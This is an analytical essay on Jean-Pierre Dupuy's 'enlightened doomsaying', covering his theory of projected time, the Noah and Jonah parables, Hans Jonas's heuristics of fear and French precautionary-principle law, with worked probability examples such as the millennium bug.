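# Jean-Pierre Dupuy's Enlightened Doomsaying and the Metaphysics of Technological Catastrophe

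## Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the difficulty of believing in a catastrophe

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French engineer and philosopher best known for proposing *catastrophisme éclairé*, or "enlightened doomsaying". He argues that people should treat a catastrophe of their own making, such as nuclear war or a ruined climate, as a fixed part of the future, because only then will they do enough to prevent it. He has spent much of his career since 2001 arguing that this advice isn't self-defeating, though it sounds so. His defence rests on an unusual theory of time. In a second body of work, mostly historical, he traces cognitive science and nanotechnology back to cybernetics, the science of control and communication in animals and machines that took shape in the United States in the 1940s.

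### An engineer turned philosopher

Dupuy trained at two of the schools that supply the French state with its technical elite. Dupuy, in *Jean-Pierre Dupuy*, his profile page at Stanford University, dates his studies at the École polytechnique to 1960–62 and at the École des Mines to 1964–66. He did not enjoy the way Polytechnique taught science. Only skill with equations counted there, as he complains in a short self-portrait for a French history journal, and nobody cared about paradoxes or controversies. In the same piece, Dupuy (2009), in *Et l’Ouphipo fut*, credits two men with turning him towards philosophy: René Girard, a literary critic who built a theory of violence and the sacred, and Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born critic of industrial society. (He also credits Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, which he saw at seventeen. On his reading of the film, the future seems to cancel the past.)

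Dupuy worked with Illich in the 1970s and contributed an essay to the French edition of Illich's book on energy and equity. Illich held that institutions, past a certain size, begin to produce the opposite of what people built them for. In its introduction to Delannoy's review of Dupuy's main book, the journal *Futuribles* credits Illich with the idea that the industrial model of development contains the causes of its own destruction.

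In 1982 Dupuy founded the Centre de recherche en épistémologie appliquée (CREA) at Polytechnique, which he directed until 1999. The center worked on self-organizing systems and the philosophy of cognitive science. By 1999 he had been teaching one quarter a year at Stanford for years, and had co-founded an institute for interdisciplinary studies there in 1987. Six of his books are most relevant to this section.

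| French edition | English edition | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994) | *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000) | Cybernetics as the origin of cognitive science |
| *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) | *How to Think About Catastrophe* (2022) | The main statement of enlightened doomsaying |
| *Petite métaphysique des tsunamis* (2005) | *A Short Treatise on the Metaphysics of Tsunamis* (2015) | Natural disaster and moral evil |
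| *La Marque du sacré* (2009) | *The Mark of the Sacred* (2013) | The religious roots of secular reason |
| *L'Avenir de l'économie* (2012) | *Economy and the Future* (2014) | Economics and a shared view of the future |
| *La Guerre qui ne peut pas avoir lieu* (2019) | *The War That Must Not Occur* (2023) | Nuclear deterrence |

Dupuy had formed the core argument of his 2002 book before the attacks of 11 September 2001. Dupuy (2004), in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé*, the paperback edition, notes that he presented a first version to civil servants on 1 March 2001, at the opening session of a seminar on risk that the French planning commission had organised with two ministries. The book is easy to mistake for a response to the attacks because it appeared a few months after them and uses them as an illustration. Childs, in *Making Catastrophe ‘Possible’*, a review of the English translation,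 places its writing in their aftermath.

### Knowing without believing

In a paper he gave at Stanford in April 2005, Dupuy argues that governments do so little about clear warnings because people find it impossible to believe that the worst will occur, even when they have every reason to know that it will. As he puts it, "we do not believe what we know". He rejects the usual explanation, that the science still leaves room for doubt, and calls scientific uncertainty at most an alibi.

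Dupuy's formula describes people who know about a danger but whose knowledge doesn't affect what they do. Someone may answer correctly when asked whether the climate is warming, yet not fear the warming, plan around it or vote with it in mind. The formula is a contradiction only on a strict reading, because philosophers normally count knowledge as a kind of belief.

Dupuy offers two pieces of evidence. He says that before anyone spoke of precaution, governments did not practise prevention either. They waited for a disaster and then acted, as if only its arrival entitled them to have foreseen it. He also cites an English researcher's "inverse principle of risk evaluation", according to which a community acknowledges a risk only to the extent that it thinks solutions exist. Both observations are plausible, but neither is a controlled test. The inverse principle also supports his argument less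 well than he suggests. If people deny risks for which they see no remedy, the obvious response is to show them one, which may not require a new theory of time.

A further difficulty is that Dupuy counted an uncertain forecast as something people "know". In 2005 he listed three reasons why the industrial way of life could hardly last another half-century: the approaching end of cheap fossil fuels, the concentration of those fuels in unstable regions, and global warming. He wrote that none of this was uncertain. The warming has continued as the experts expected. But the end of cheap fuel was much less certain, and within about ten years shale drilling had brought American oil and gas prices down sharply. Some people who didn't believe in that part of the catastrophe were right to doubt it. Dupuy's diagnosis works best where the evidence is overwhelming and people still don't act.

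Dupuy takes his description of the experience from the French philosopher Henri Bergson, who learned on 4 August 1914 that Germany had declared war on France. Bergson recalled that until then war had seemed to him "at one and the same time as probable and as impossible". He had expected the arrival of something so enormous to be more difficult, so when war came he was shaken but also felt a kind of admiration for how easily an abstraction had become a fact.

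Bergson's remark that "the artist creates the possible at the same time as the real" offers a way to understand this. Nobody could have identified *Hamlet* as a possible play before Shakespeare wrote it, but afterwards it seemed to have been possible all along. Dupuy, with some hesitation, extends this idea to destruction. After 11 September people said that the worst horror had now become possible, which implies that it had not been possible before. Dupuy takes this way of speaking seriously. He holds that a catastrophe becomes possible only by occurring, contrary to the common-sense view that whatever happens must already have been possible.

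Taken literally, the claim fits 1914 badly. General staffs had drawn up plans for a war between France and Germany, and Bergson himself thought one probable. Everybody knew that war could happen, but they had no sense that it could happen to them, that summer. This weaker reading is enough for Dupuy's practical point about prevention. People must believe a catastrophe is possible before it occurs if they are to prevent it. If they succeed, the event never happens, so it still seems impossible and their efforts look like a waste. If they fail, they get used to the catastrophe. Dupuy notes that less than a month after the World Trade Center fell, American officials were already reminding the public how grave the event had been.

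### Two pictures of time

Dupuy thinks this failure of belief comes from something deeper than psychology, an assumption about whether the future is real. He follows Hans Jonas, a German philosopher of technology who held that ethics requires metaphysics, a general account of what exists. Dupuy contrasts two metaphysical accounts of time and gives a small drawing of each in *Principe de précaution et catastrophisme éclairé* (Dupuy, 2003).

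Occurring time (*temps de l'histoire*) is the ordinary picture of time, which Dupuy draws as a decision tree. A line starts in the past and branches repeatedly, wherever events could go more than one way. The past is fixed and the future is open. Actual history is one path through the tree, and the other branches remain things that could have happened. Shores (2022), whose *Diabolical Diagramming* compares Dupuy with the philosopher Gilles Deleuze, gives the familiar example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's chart of possible warming paths for this century. The paths range from about 1.5 °C to nearly 5 °C, depending on what governments do.

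On this view, a prevented catastrophe is a possibility that was never realized, and it will always be true that it could have happened. A warning describes what would happen if nobody acted, so it is not strictly a prediction. Dupuy's example is Bison Futé, the French traffic service, which announces jams so that drivers will choose another road. If the road is then clear, nobody accuses the service of error.

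Dupuy's alternative is projected time (*temps du projet*), which he draws as a loop between two points, past and future. He labels the arrow from past to future "causal production" and the returning arrow "anticipation/reaction". People form an expectation of the future, react to it, and by reacting bring that same future about. The returning arrow stands for what people now expect, so nothing has to travel backwards in time.

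Dupuy adds a much stronger condition than a self-fulfilling forecast requires. In projected time the future is fixed, and any event that belongs neither to the present nor to the future is impossible. As he says himself, this makes prevention in the ordinary sense unthinkable in projected time. A forecaster has to look instead for a fixed point, a forecast that still comes true after people have heard it and reacted to it.

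Dupuy prefers the loop because he thinks the tree makes a threat seem unreal. He argues roughly that people believe they are free and could always act otherwise, and so infer that statements about future free actions, such as "John will pay back his debt tomorrow", are not yet true or false. If no such statement is true, the future is not real and contains nothing to fear. Dupuy calls the step from free will to an unreal future a plain logical fallacy, though he leaves the proof to his more technical work. In a later book, *The War That Must Not Occur*, he writes, "If catastrophe is merely possible, then its non-occurrence is equally possible," and concludes that the wish to delay it lacks a sufficient motive.

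This argument seems too quick. Two outcomes can both be possible without being equally likely, and someone who puts the chance of disaster at nine in ten has an excellent reason to act without giving up the branching picture of time. People also insure their houses against fires they do not expect. Dupuy would need to show that mere possibilities fail to move people when the disaster is large, unprecedented and collective. That is an empirical claim, and it may well be true, but he relies on examples like Bergson's to support it. Shores points out that the branching picture tempts people with a comfortable thought, that there is always some chance the world is already on a safe path, whatever anyone does.

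The loop can also create the opposite temptation, fatalism, the view that what will happen will happen whatever anyone does. Dupuy insists that he means a different kind of necessity, because people may be able to postpone the catastrophe indefinitely. He describes his position as a third, beyond fatalism and complacency.

### Choosing a metaphysics for its use

Dupuy often defends projected time as useful without arguing that it is the correct account of time. Shores reports that, in a 2013 talk at Stanford, Dupuy required a metaphysics to be consistent and "not true, but useful" for the problem at hand. Dupuy thinks ordinary branching time fails the second requirement because it leaves people unmoved.

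For support Dupuy appeals to Henri Poincaré, the mathematician, who had passed through the same two schools a century earlier. Poincaré wrote in 1898 that we choose one geometry over another "not because it is more true, but because it is the more convenient". Dupuy applies this to the curved geometry that physicists use in relativity. (The application is later than Poincaré's remark, and Poincaré himself expected Euclid's geometry to remain the most convenient.)

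The comparison shows only that a serious thinker can adopt a framework without claiming that it copies reality. Poincaré could treat geometry this way because he thought physicists could describe the same measurements in either system, as long as they adjusted the rest of their physics to match. The calculations work whether or not anyone believes in the geometry. But projected time is supposed to work by changing what people fear and do, so it seems they would have to believe in it.

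This raises the worry that people cannot believe something just because believing it would be useful. If someone offers a man a fortune to believe it is raining when the sky is clear, he can say it is raining or open an umbrella, but he can't make himself believe it. If the problem is that people don't believe in the catastrophe, telling them that believing in it would do them good doesn't obviously help.

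Dupuy's wording in 2003 suggests an answer. He describes his method as reasoning *as if* (*comme si*) regarding a catastrophe as possible were equivalent to thinking that it will occur, and occur necessarily. He adds that this constrains what to count as possible and does not justify treating every small fear as a certainty. People can reason as if something were true at will. An engineer designs a dyke as if the worst flood on record were coming, without any belief about when it will come. Perhaps institutions could treat a climate disaster or a nuclear war the same way, by writing it into their rules.

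This answer gives up much of what made the proposal distinctive. The engineer does very well with ordinary branching time. And people who know that a supposition is only a supposition may remain as Dupuy found them, well informed and unmoved. Dupuy also does not always keep to the modest version. In *On the Rationality and Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence*, Dupuy (2021) calls the claim that the potential and the actual coincide "an ontological theory", meaning a theory about what there is. The 2005 paper also describes the future as real and fixed, without any "as if". A reader can take projected time as a useful exercise or as a thesis about reality, and Dupuy has encouraged both readings. The exercise is easier to adopt, though the thesis would frighten people more if they accepted it.

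Getting many people to accept projected time is a separate problem. Shores doubts that everyone with influence over the future, including fossil fuel interests, would understand it, want to adopt it, and then coordinate with the others to their own disadvantage. Shores also quotes Dupuy's concession that enlightened doomsaying "is not a blueprint for political action".

Even a willing audience would face the difficulty that Dupuy places at the centre of his theory. People will avert a catastrophe only if it looks certain to them, but if they avert it, it was not certain. Dupuy illustrates this with the judge in Voltaire's *Zadig* who kills people because it is written that they will commit crimes, which ensures that the crimes never take place. A successful prophet of doom similarly prevents the catastrophe he foretells.

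## Noah and Jonah: prophets who hope to be wrong

Dupuy often illustrates the successful prophet with a parable by Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German Jewish philosopher. Anders studied at Marburg with Hans Jonas and Hannah Arendt, whom he later married, and wrote about Hiroshima for decades. He retold the biblical flood more than once. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, Dupuy quotes one version at length from a French study that closely follows Anders's German.

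In this version, Noah is tired of announcing a flood that never comes and that nobody takes seriously. He puts on sackcloth and ashes, which custom allows only to a man mourning a beloved child or his wife. A crowd gathers and asks who has died. He answers that many people have, including them. Amused, they ask when this happened. "Tomorrow," he says. He explains that by the day after tomorrow "the flood will be something that has been", and nobody will be left to mourn, so he is mourning them in advance. Then he goes home, washes off the ashes and returns to his workshop. That evening a carpenter comes and offers to help him build an ark, "so that it may become false", and later a roofer comes too, having noticed rain over the mountains.

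Noah had been giving these people the same information for years, and they responded only when he behaved as if the flood had already happened. Dupuy reads the scene as an example of projected time, with the flood as a fixed part of the future. He thinks prophets need a device like this because people can refuse to believe almost anything. He cites Primo Levi, who asked why many European Jews did not believe in the extermination even on the platform at Auschwitz. Levi answered with an old German adage: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist."

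But the parable fits ordinary branching time at least as well. The ark doesn't stop the flood. The carpenter believes that the water is coming and that he might survive it, and he hopes to make Noah's announcement of his death false. If he thought his death was as settled as Noah claimed, he would have no reason to help build the ark.

Jonah is a purer case, because the disaster he announces never arrives. God orders him to tell the people of Nineveh that they will be punished for their wickedness. Jonah runs away, spends three days inside a giant fish, and finally delivers the message that the city will fall in forty days. The people fast and put on sackcloth, and God spares them. According to *Diabolical Diagramming*, Dupuy thinks Jonah fled because he foresaw this ending. He would prophesy one thing, something else would happen because he had prophesied it, and he would turn out to be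 a false prophet. Dupuy (2010), in *Penser les événements extrêmes*, calls this predicament "Jonas's paradox". (The name is a pun, since the prophet and the philosopher are both Jonas in French.)

The Bible only partly supports this reading. Jonah does tell God that he fled because he knew God would relent, but he complains about God's mercy and never mentions his own reputation. The king of Nineveh's response also fits Dupuy's theory badly. Jonah's message was unconditional, yet when the king orders the fast, he says "Who knows?" and adds that God may yet change his mind. In both stories, people act because they find the disaster credible and also think they may escape it. Dupuy explains the first belief well, but to allow for the second he has to build a small chance of failure into the forecast.

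### What a quiet outcome proves

Jonah had reason to worry about his reputation. Dupuy points out that the doomsayer loses either way. If the disaster comes, nobody thanks him for the warning, and some may accuse him of having caused it. If it doesn't come, people mock him and rarely consider that it may have been averted because somebody listened. Hans Jonas called it "the height of injustice" to deride alarmists because things did not turn out so badly, since "to have been wrong may have been their merit."

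The important word is "may", because anyone whose forecast failed can offer the same excuse. A small calculation shows how much the excuse is worth. Suppose that someone thinks it equally likely that a warning was sound or unsound, where "sound" means that the disaster would certainly have come if nobody had acted. People do act, and the prevention works 95 times in 100. In 200 such cases, 100 warnings are sound, and 95 of those end quietly. The other 100 are unsound and all end quietly. So 95 of the 195 quiet outcomes followed a sound warning:

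P(sound | no disaster) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.487

When nothing happens, belief in the warning should fall from 50% to about 49%. The quiet outcome is therefore almost no evidence for the person who says "nothing happened, so they were wrong". It doesn't support the alarmist who says "nothing happened, so we saved you" either, because belief in the warning never rises above 50%.

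The result depends heavily on how well prevention works. If it works only half the time, a quiet outcome lowers belief in the threat to 33%, or to zero if nobody did anything to prevent it. If a threat returns every year and prevention has an independent 5% chance of failing each time, ten quiet years lower belief to about 37%. An alarmist who claims credit every year for a near-perfect defence should therefore expect people to become gradually more doubtful.

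The millennium bug is a good test because some countries prepared for it much more than others. For decades programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. Some experts warned of failures in banking, power supply and air traffic. Estimates of worldwide repair costs ranged from $300 billion to $600 billion, and the US Department of Commerce put the American share at about $100 billion. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and many people concluded that the whole affair had been a hoax or a panic.

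By the calculation above, the quiet night in the United States shows very little, because American firms had done the repairs. Italy, Russia and South Korea are better evidence, because they had prepared much less and also had few serious problems. Suppose a poorly prepared country had only a 20% chance of getting through quietly if the dire version of the warning was sound. Then its quiet night should lower belief in the dire version from 50% to about 17%.

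The comparison is imperfect, though, because some of these countries depended less on old computer systems, and all of them could use software that manufacturers had already corrected for other customers. If that raised their chance of a quiet night to 60%, belief in the dire version falls only to about 38%. These percentages are illustrative, not measured, but any reasonable numbers would make the laggards' experience stronger evidence against the dire version than America's.

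A more modest version of the warning was right. Engineers found the date fault in many programs before the deadline, but they missed some. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women for several months in 2000, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from a screening test for Down's syndrome. Much of the repair work therefore seems to have been worth doing, though the predictions of general breakdown were probably exaggerated.

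Dupuy treats the self-defeating warning as a puzzle about the reality of the future. In this case the problem was largely one of evidence, which people could find in the faulty code and in the places that did little to prepare. Such evidence is harder to find when a danger threatens the whole world, because there is no unprepared country for comparison. People then have to judge the warning mostly by its mechanism, for example by checking the physics of warming, which they can do before the outcome is known.

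### Jonas's duty to be afraid

Jonas's defence of alarmists is part of a larger argument in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, which appeared in German in 1979 and in English in 1984. The book influenced the German Greens, and Jonas recalled in his memoirs that members of all parties invoked his name in the Bundestag.

Hans Jonas starts from the new reach of technical power. In his essay *Technology and Responsibility*, he says all earlier ethics assumed that the human condition was fixed, that people could readily work out the human good from it, and that human action, and therefore responsibility, had a narrow range. Someone who dealt fairly with the people around him did not need to forecast the next century. Modern technology changed this, because people can now ruin the conditions of human life without anybody behaving especially badly. Ferguson (2025), in *Toward a "strong" normativity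 of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle*, notes that Jonas considered this slow disaster a greater threat than nuclear war, a controversial view in 1979. People fear a bomb without being prompted, but few fear what their way of life will do to strangers in two hundred years.

Jonas therefore proposes a duty to imagine distant harm. This duty is the core of his heuristics of fear, where "heuristics" has its old sense of a method of discovery. Dinneen (2014), in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, explains that Jonas reverses ordinary casuistry, which applies a known principle to a new case. Jonas imagines the case first and looks for the principle in people's recoil from it. One of his examples is Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Its citizens are healthy and content, so a reader who is appalled anyway discovers that he values something besides health and contentment. The forecast behind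 the imagined case needn't be certain, since it serves only to reveal the value. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015), in *Heurystyka strachu*, likewise defends fear as a way of recognising what matters by perceiving that it is at stake.

People can picture a harm vividly and still feel nothing, so Jonas adds a second duty, to let oneself be moved. He calls the result "a spiritual sort of fear", which people have to cultivate. One might object that nobody can feel an emotion on command. Ferguson replies that people can at least direct their imagination. A driver who once narrowly avoided a collision can recall it when she approaches the same junction, and she will probably take more care even if she isn't really frightened. This reply seems right, and it makes Jonas's demand easier to meet than Dupuy's demand for belief, because people can decide to spend an hour thinking about what a catastrophe would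 be like.

Ferguson still finds gaps in Jonas's account, which doesn't say whether children have this duty or how much fear is enough. Jonas may also underestimate people's ability to act on an argument without much emotion. Fear sometimes paralyses people, and experiments would be needed to find out how often.

Jonas then argues that decisions should give the bad forecast priority over the good one, because the stakes are so large and prediction is so weak. This rule rests on an axiom that nobody may gamble with the existence or the essence of humanity as a whole. A man may risk his own savings on a new business, but humanity isn't his to risk, however large the prize. Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning, by contrast, allows a large enough benefit to outweigh a small enough chance of extinction.

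Jonas's imperative is to act so that the effects of one's action are compatible with "the permanence of genuine human life". The word "genuine" means that bare survival is not enough. When Jonas first states the imperative, he admits that he has not proved it. Later he argues that nature contains purposes, that having purposes is better than having none, and that humans have a special place because they alone can take responsibility for other living things. Even then, as Dinneen points out, Jonas concedes in an endnote that the argument "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". Someone without that preference could consistently reject this foundation. Few people would, so the weakness probably matters more to philosophers than to governments.

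Dupuy takes from Jonas what he calls an aporia, a difficulty with no apparent way out. When technology can do enormous harm, people have to judge it by its consequences, so they have to foresee them. But the same technology sets off processes too complex to foresee. People therefore seem to have a duty to do something impossible, and nobody can have such a duty. Dupuy concludes that only a radical change in metaphysics offers an escape.

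That conclusion seems too drastic, because the contradiction arises only if the duty is to predict what will happen. Jonas asks for less. He says that "the mere knowledge of possibilities" is enough for his method, though not for prediction. A town on a river can refuse to build a hospital on the flood plain even though it cannot forecast the year of its next great flood. The harder problem is harms that nobody has imagined. Manufacturers began putting chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators around 1930 because they were safer than the poisonous gases then in use, and scientists recognised the threat to the ozone layer only in the 1970s. Conscientious fear would not have revealed that threat in 1930, and it's hard to see how a different theory of time would have helped.

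### Worst cases and well-informed tyrants

Critics of rules like Jonas's often object that following the bad forecast doesn't help anyone choose, because every option has a worst case. A government that closes its reactors for fear of a nuclear accident may burn more coal and worsen climate change, while one that builds reactors to limit climate change may risk an accident.

Jonas can answer part of this objection. His rule covers only threats to humanity's existence or essence, and most dangers, including most reactor accidents, fall far short of that. He also distinguishes between taking a great risk to escape a disaster and taking one to improve a life that is already tolerable, and he thinks most technological gambles are of the second kind. Finally, he calls fear a "first word" in the search for the good, and surely not the last. But if both a new technology and the refusal to use it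 could end civilization, people still have to compare probabilities.

A more troubling objection is political. If the public is short-sighted and only specialists can see the danger, it may seem that specialists should rule. Jonas himself considered whether an ecological crisis might require a "well-intentioned, well-informed tyranny possessed of the right insights", and whether its rulers might need Plato's "noble lie", a deception for the public good. Dinneen reports the main criticisms. Kerry Whiteside argues that authoritarian politics follows from Jonas's reliance on a science that most people cannot understand, and that Jonas compares real democracies with an idealized communism. Marianna Gensabella Furnari finds the noble lie self-contradictory because it coerces people into a responsibility that ought to arise from freedom.

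Dinneen defends Jonas by reading these passages as exercises in the heuristics of fear, in which Jonas describes the tyranny so that readers will change their habits while they still have a choice. This reading has some support. Jonas wanted change to come "freely if possible, compelled if necessary", and he hoped that the grim truth might inspire the many as well as the few. Dinneen also shows that Jonas discussed the failings of actual communist states. But almost any authoritarian proposal could pass as a warning on this reading, and Jonas's praise for the frugality that Marxism preached looks sincere.

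The noble lie also undermines later warnings, because a public that learns its experts exaggerate for its own good will presume the next warning is probably false. Dinneen admits that the line between a worst case and the truth may blur in public debate. Jonas's alarmists deserve the benefit of the doubt only if they believed what they said.

### A duty to whom?

Dupuy accepts much of Jonas's argument but rejects the usual explanation of why the future matters. In *Penser les événements extrêmes* he dismisses "concern for future generations", a phrase he finds even in the preamble to the French constitution, as a refuge for lazy minds. He doubts that anyone can really feel such concern for people more than two generations away, and he thinks no philosopher has justified it.

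Dupuy's main example is John Rawls, the American philosopher who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Rawls asked what principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own place in society. One of his answers was that inequalities must benefit the worst off. Dupuy raises two problems with extending this across time. First, Rawls's contract depends on reciprocity, and later generations can give nothing back to earlier ones. Second, if history is progress, the earliest generation is the worst off and yet the only one able to help all the others. Under a rule that favours the worst off, that generation should save nothing. Rawls saw the difficulty and proposed a separate principle for savings, which Dupuy calls vague and provisional.

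The second problem largely disappears in the case that interests Dupuy most. If people today are ruining the climate, later generations may be worse off than the present one, and a rule that favours the worst off then supports sacrifices now. The lack of reciprocity remains. Dupuy tries to supply the missing reciprocity by arguing that the future gives the present its meaning. He borrows an example from Sartre, who said that the meaning of the French Revolution stays open as long as free people exist to take it up. If humanity destroyed itself, Dupuy argues, it would also destroy the meaning of everything earlier generations had done. The duty to prevent this is therefore owed to the fate of humanity, "in relation to ourselves, here and now", and not to future persons as holders of rights.

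Dupuy is closer to Jonas than he seems. Jonas also held that people who do not yet exist have no rights, and he based the imperative on the idea of humanity. But he asked his readers to fear the particular misfortunes of later generations as well, and Dupuy thinks most people cannot feel that fear. Dupuy may be right about the psychology, since a reason that concerns one's own life and work is likely to move more people than the welfare of strangers in the year 2300.

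Dupuy's view explains why extinction would be terrible, but it doesn't fully explain what is wrong with a catastrophe. If a few million people survived in misery and still debated the French Revolution, the past would remain meaningful, but their condition would also be a catastrophe. Dupuy seems to agree, since he says elsewhere that our descendants must not end up where "no human life worthy of the name is possible". If so, how those descendants live matters, and part of the reason to protect them is their own sake.

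## The precautionary principle in French law and Dupuy's case against it

When Dupuy first presented his theory in 2001, France already had a legal rule for dangers that science had not confirmed, the precautionary principle. Parliament first defined it in the Barnier law of 2 February 1995, named after Michel Barnier, then environment minister. Under that law, a lack of certainty, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, must not delay effective and proportionate measures, at an economically acceptable cost, against a risk of grave and irreversible damage to the environment.

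Dupuy credits this definition to the Barnier law in his French paper of 2003 and to the Maastricht treaty in his English paper of 2005. The Barnier law is the correct source. According to *La position du Medef sur le principe de précaution*, a paper from the French employers' federation, the treaty brought the principle into European law without defining it. Réseau Environnement Santé reproduces the full Barnier wording, which matches Dupuy's quotation clause by clause.

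The slip doesn't damage his argument, but it hides how much the wording varies. The Rio Declaration of 1992 covers damage that is serious *or* irreversible, while the Barnier law requires both. France changed its wording in 2005, when it gave the principle constitutional rank in Article 5 of the Environment Charter. The article applies when damage, though scientifically uncertain, could affect the environment gravely and irreversibly. Public authorities must then assess the risk and adopt "provisional and proportionate" measures to prevent the damage. As Le Quotidien du Médecin noted, the article leaves out the 1995 law's reference to an "economically acceptable cost".

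In 1999, between the two texts, the prime minister asked Philippe Kourilsky, a biologist, and Geneviève Viney, a professor of civil law, for a report to clarify the principle. In the report, published in 2000, they assigned prevention to "known" risks and precaution to "potential" ones. Mad cow disease, one of the cases in their annexes, illustrates the difference. In the late 1980s nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef, so the risk was potential. It became a known risk in 1996, when British scientists linked the disease to human deaths. Zaccaï (2002), in *De la prévention à la précaution, et réciproquement*, found the border between the two categories blurred.

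### Uncertainty that research cannot remove

Dupuy sees an older distinction behind this one. In 1921 the American economist Frank Knight and the British economist John Maynard Keynes separately distinguished risk from uncertainty. People face a risk when they can base a probability on observed frequencies, as an insurer does with house fires, and uncertainty when they can't.

Leonard Savage, an American statistician, largely erased this distinction from decision theory in the 1950s. He showed that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions of consistency chooses as if he had a probability for every event, with or without frequencies to go on. Suppose an urn holds black and white balls in an unknown ratio, and a gambler thinks it equally likely that a quarter, a half or three quarters of them are black. His probability of drawing black is:

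P(black) = (0.25 + 0.5 + 0.75) / 3 = 0.5

He should therefore bet on this urn exactly as he would on one he knows to be half black. On this view precaution is only prevention with less reliable numbers. Dupuy complains that applying the principle usually does amount to a dressed-up cost-benefit analysis.

One could resist Savage by rejecting his conditions. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, argued that many reasonable people would rather bet on the known urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single probability can explain this, because black and white cannot both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. Dupuy instead argues that the uncertainty about new threats is objective rather than epistemic, meaning that it doesn't come from a gap in knowledge that more research could fill. An infinite calculator could predict the fall of a die from the laws of physics,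 but human beings will never be infinite calculators, so Dupuy counts the die's uncertainty as objective for us. The uncertainty about new threats is worse, because each is a singular event with no record of repeated trials.

His first reason is that ecosystems have tipping points. They absorb a lot of damage and then suddenly change into something else, so the warning comes only when it is too late. Far from the threshold, cost-benefit analysis shows no cost. Close to it, Dupuy thinks the analysis is meaningless, because people must avoid crossing the threshold at any cost. He adds in the French version that nobody knows where the thresholds are. But that is an ordinary gap in knowledge, and research has begun to fill it in some places. Stephen Carpenter, an American ecologist, and his colleagues gradually added predatory fish to a small lake in Michigan and found statistical signs of a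 shift in its food web more than a year before the shift was complete. Not every ecosystem will show such signs, but Dupuy was wrong to rule out advance warning in principle.

The second reason is that positive feedback in technical systems can amplify a small early accident into an outcome that looks inevitable from inside. This makes the path unpredictable, but probabilities can sometimes still be calculated. If an urn starts with one black and one white ball, and each ball drawn is returned along with another of the same colour, the proportion of black eventually settles at a value nobody can predict in advance. Yet mathematicians can prove that every proportion is equally likely. Real technologies are much less tidy than this urn, so the practical difficulty of assigning probabilities remains, but it doesn't follow from feedback alone.

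Dupuy's third reason is logical. Nobody can fully predict a future discovery, because doing so would mean having already made it. Similarly, in his example of a financial bubble, if investors learned that it would burst in June, they would sell now and it would burst now. This is a good argument about events that depend on what people come to know, which include the future of technology and much of the economy. It has little bearing on questions such as whether a pesticide kills bees.

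Dupuy also argues that uncertainty undermines the principle itself. Officials can apply it only if they know they are uncertain, and sometimes they are unaware of their ignorance. Refrigerator manufacturers in 1930 were unaware of theirs about chlorofluorocarbons. But every rule for avoiding harm has this limit, including Dupuy's.

Dupuy's narrower criticism, of the hope that research will eventually settle the matter, still stands. He predicted that any precautionary policy would include an order to do more research, and he was right. Article 5 requires risk assessment, and France Stratégie (2024) says the principle must trigger research programmes on the existing uncertainties. Dupuy points out that further study sometimes reveals complications and leaves the decision-maker less certain than before. In such cases "provisional" measures may have to last indefinitely, and a government that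 treats them as a stopgap will probably lift them too soon. But the central rule, that doubt must not delay action, works equally well whether the doubt is temporary or permanent.

### Judging a gamble after the fact

Dupuy's second argument concerns moral luck, the idea that how we should judge an action can depend on results outside the agent's control. He begins with an urn in which two thirds of the balls are black. A gambler should bet on black every time. If a white ball comes out, his bet was still the right one, because later information doesn't affect whether a bet was rational.

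Moral judgment seems to work differently. Suppose a man drives home drunk in the rain, brakes too late at a red light and skids over the pedestrian crossing. If he hits and kills a child, both the law and other people will judge him far more harshly than if the crossing had been empty. Dupuy adds that even a sober driver who did nothing wrong would judge himself differently if he had killed a child.

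His last example comes from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. A painter, whom Williams calls Gauguin, leaves his wife and children for Tahiti, hoping to become a great artist. Williams argues that only success could justify the decision, and Gauguin cannot know beforehand whether he will succeed. Dupuy thinks humanity has made a choice of this kind by developing its technical powers. Whether that choice was justified will depend on how things turn out. Because people can already know this, Dupuy argues, they should make sure that their descendants never have to say "too late".

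The analogy supports caution less than Dupuy supposes. Gauguin's success would vindicate him, so if humanity takes an outrageous risk and gets away with it, moral luck seems to vindicate humanity as well. To conclude that we shouldn't take the risk, Dupuy needs the further premise that no success could make up for the possible loss. That premise comes from Jonas's ban on gambling with humanity, not from moral luck. Many philosophers also deny that the two drunk drivers differ in how wrongly they acted. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the philosopher Christian Munthe asks for decisions that people can defend on the information they had at the time, even if the outcome is bad.

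Dupuy also underrates what formal decision theory can do with hindsight. Under the minimax regret rule, which needs no probabilities, people choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson illustrates it with a dying lake. Adding iron acetate may save the lake but will harm animals that drink from it. He scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5.

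| | Only iron saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Regret is the gap between an outcome and the best available outcome in the same column. The maximum regret is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favours adding iron. A rival rule, maximin, compares only the worst outcome of each option and favours doing nothing, because −12 is better than −17. Hansson considers maximin the truly precautionary rule. Whichever rule is better, a planner can take future hindsight into account without any doctrine of moral luck, so the second argument against the principle fails.

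### Is doubt only an alibi?

Dupuy considers his third argument the most important. He faults the principle for blaming people's inaction on uncertainty, whereas he thinks they fail to act because they don't believe what they know. Dupuy (2013) repeats in *The Precautionary Principle and Enlightened Doomsaying* that the principle "mistakes its target".

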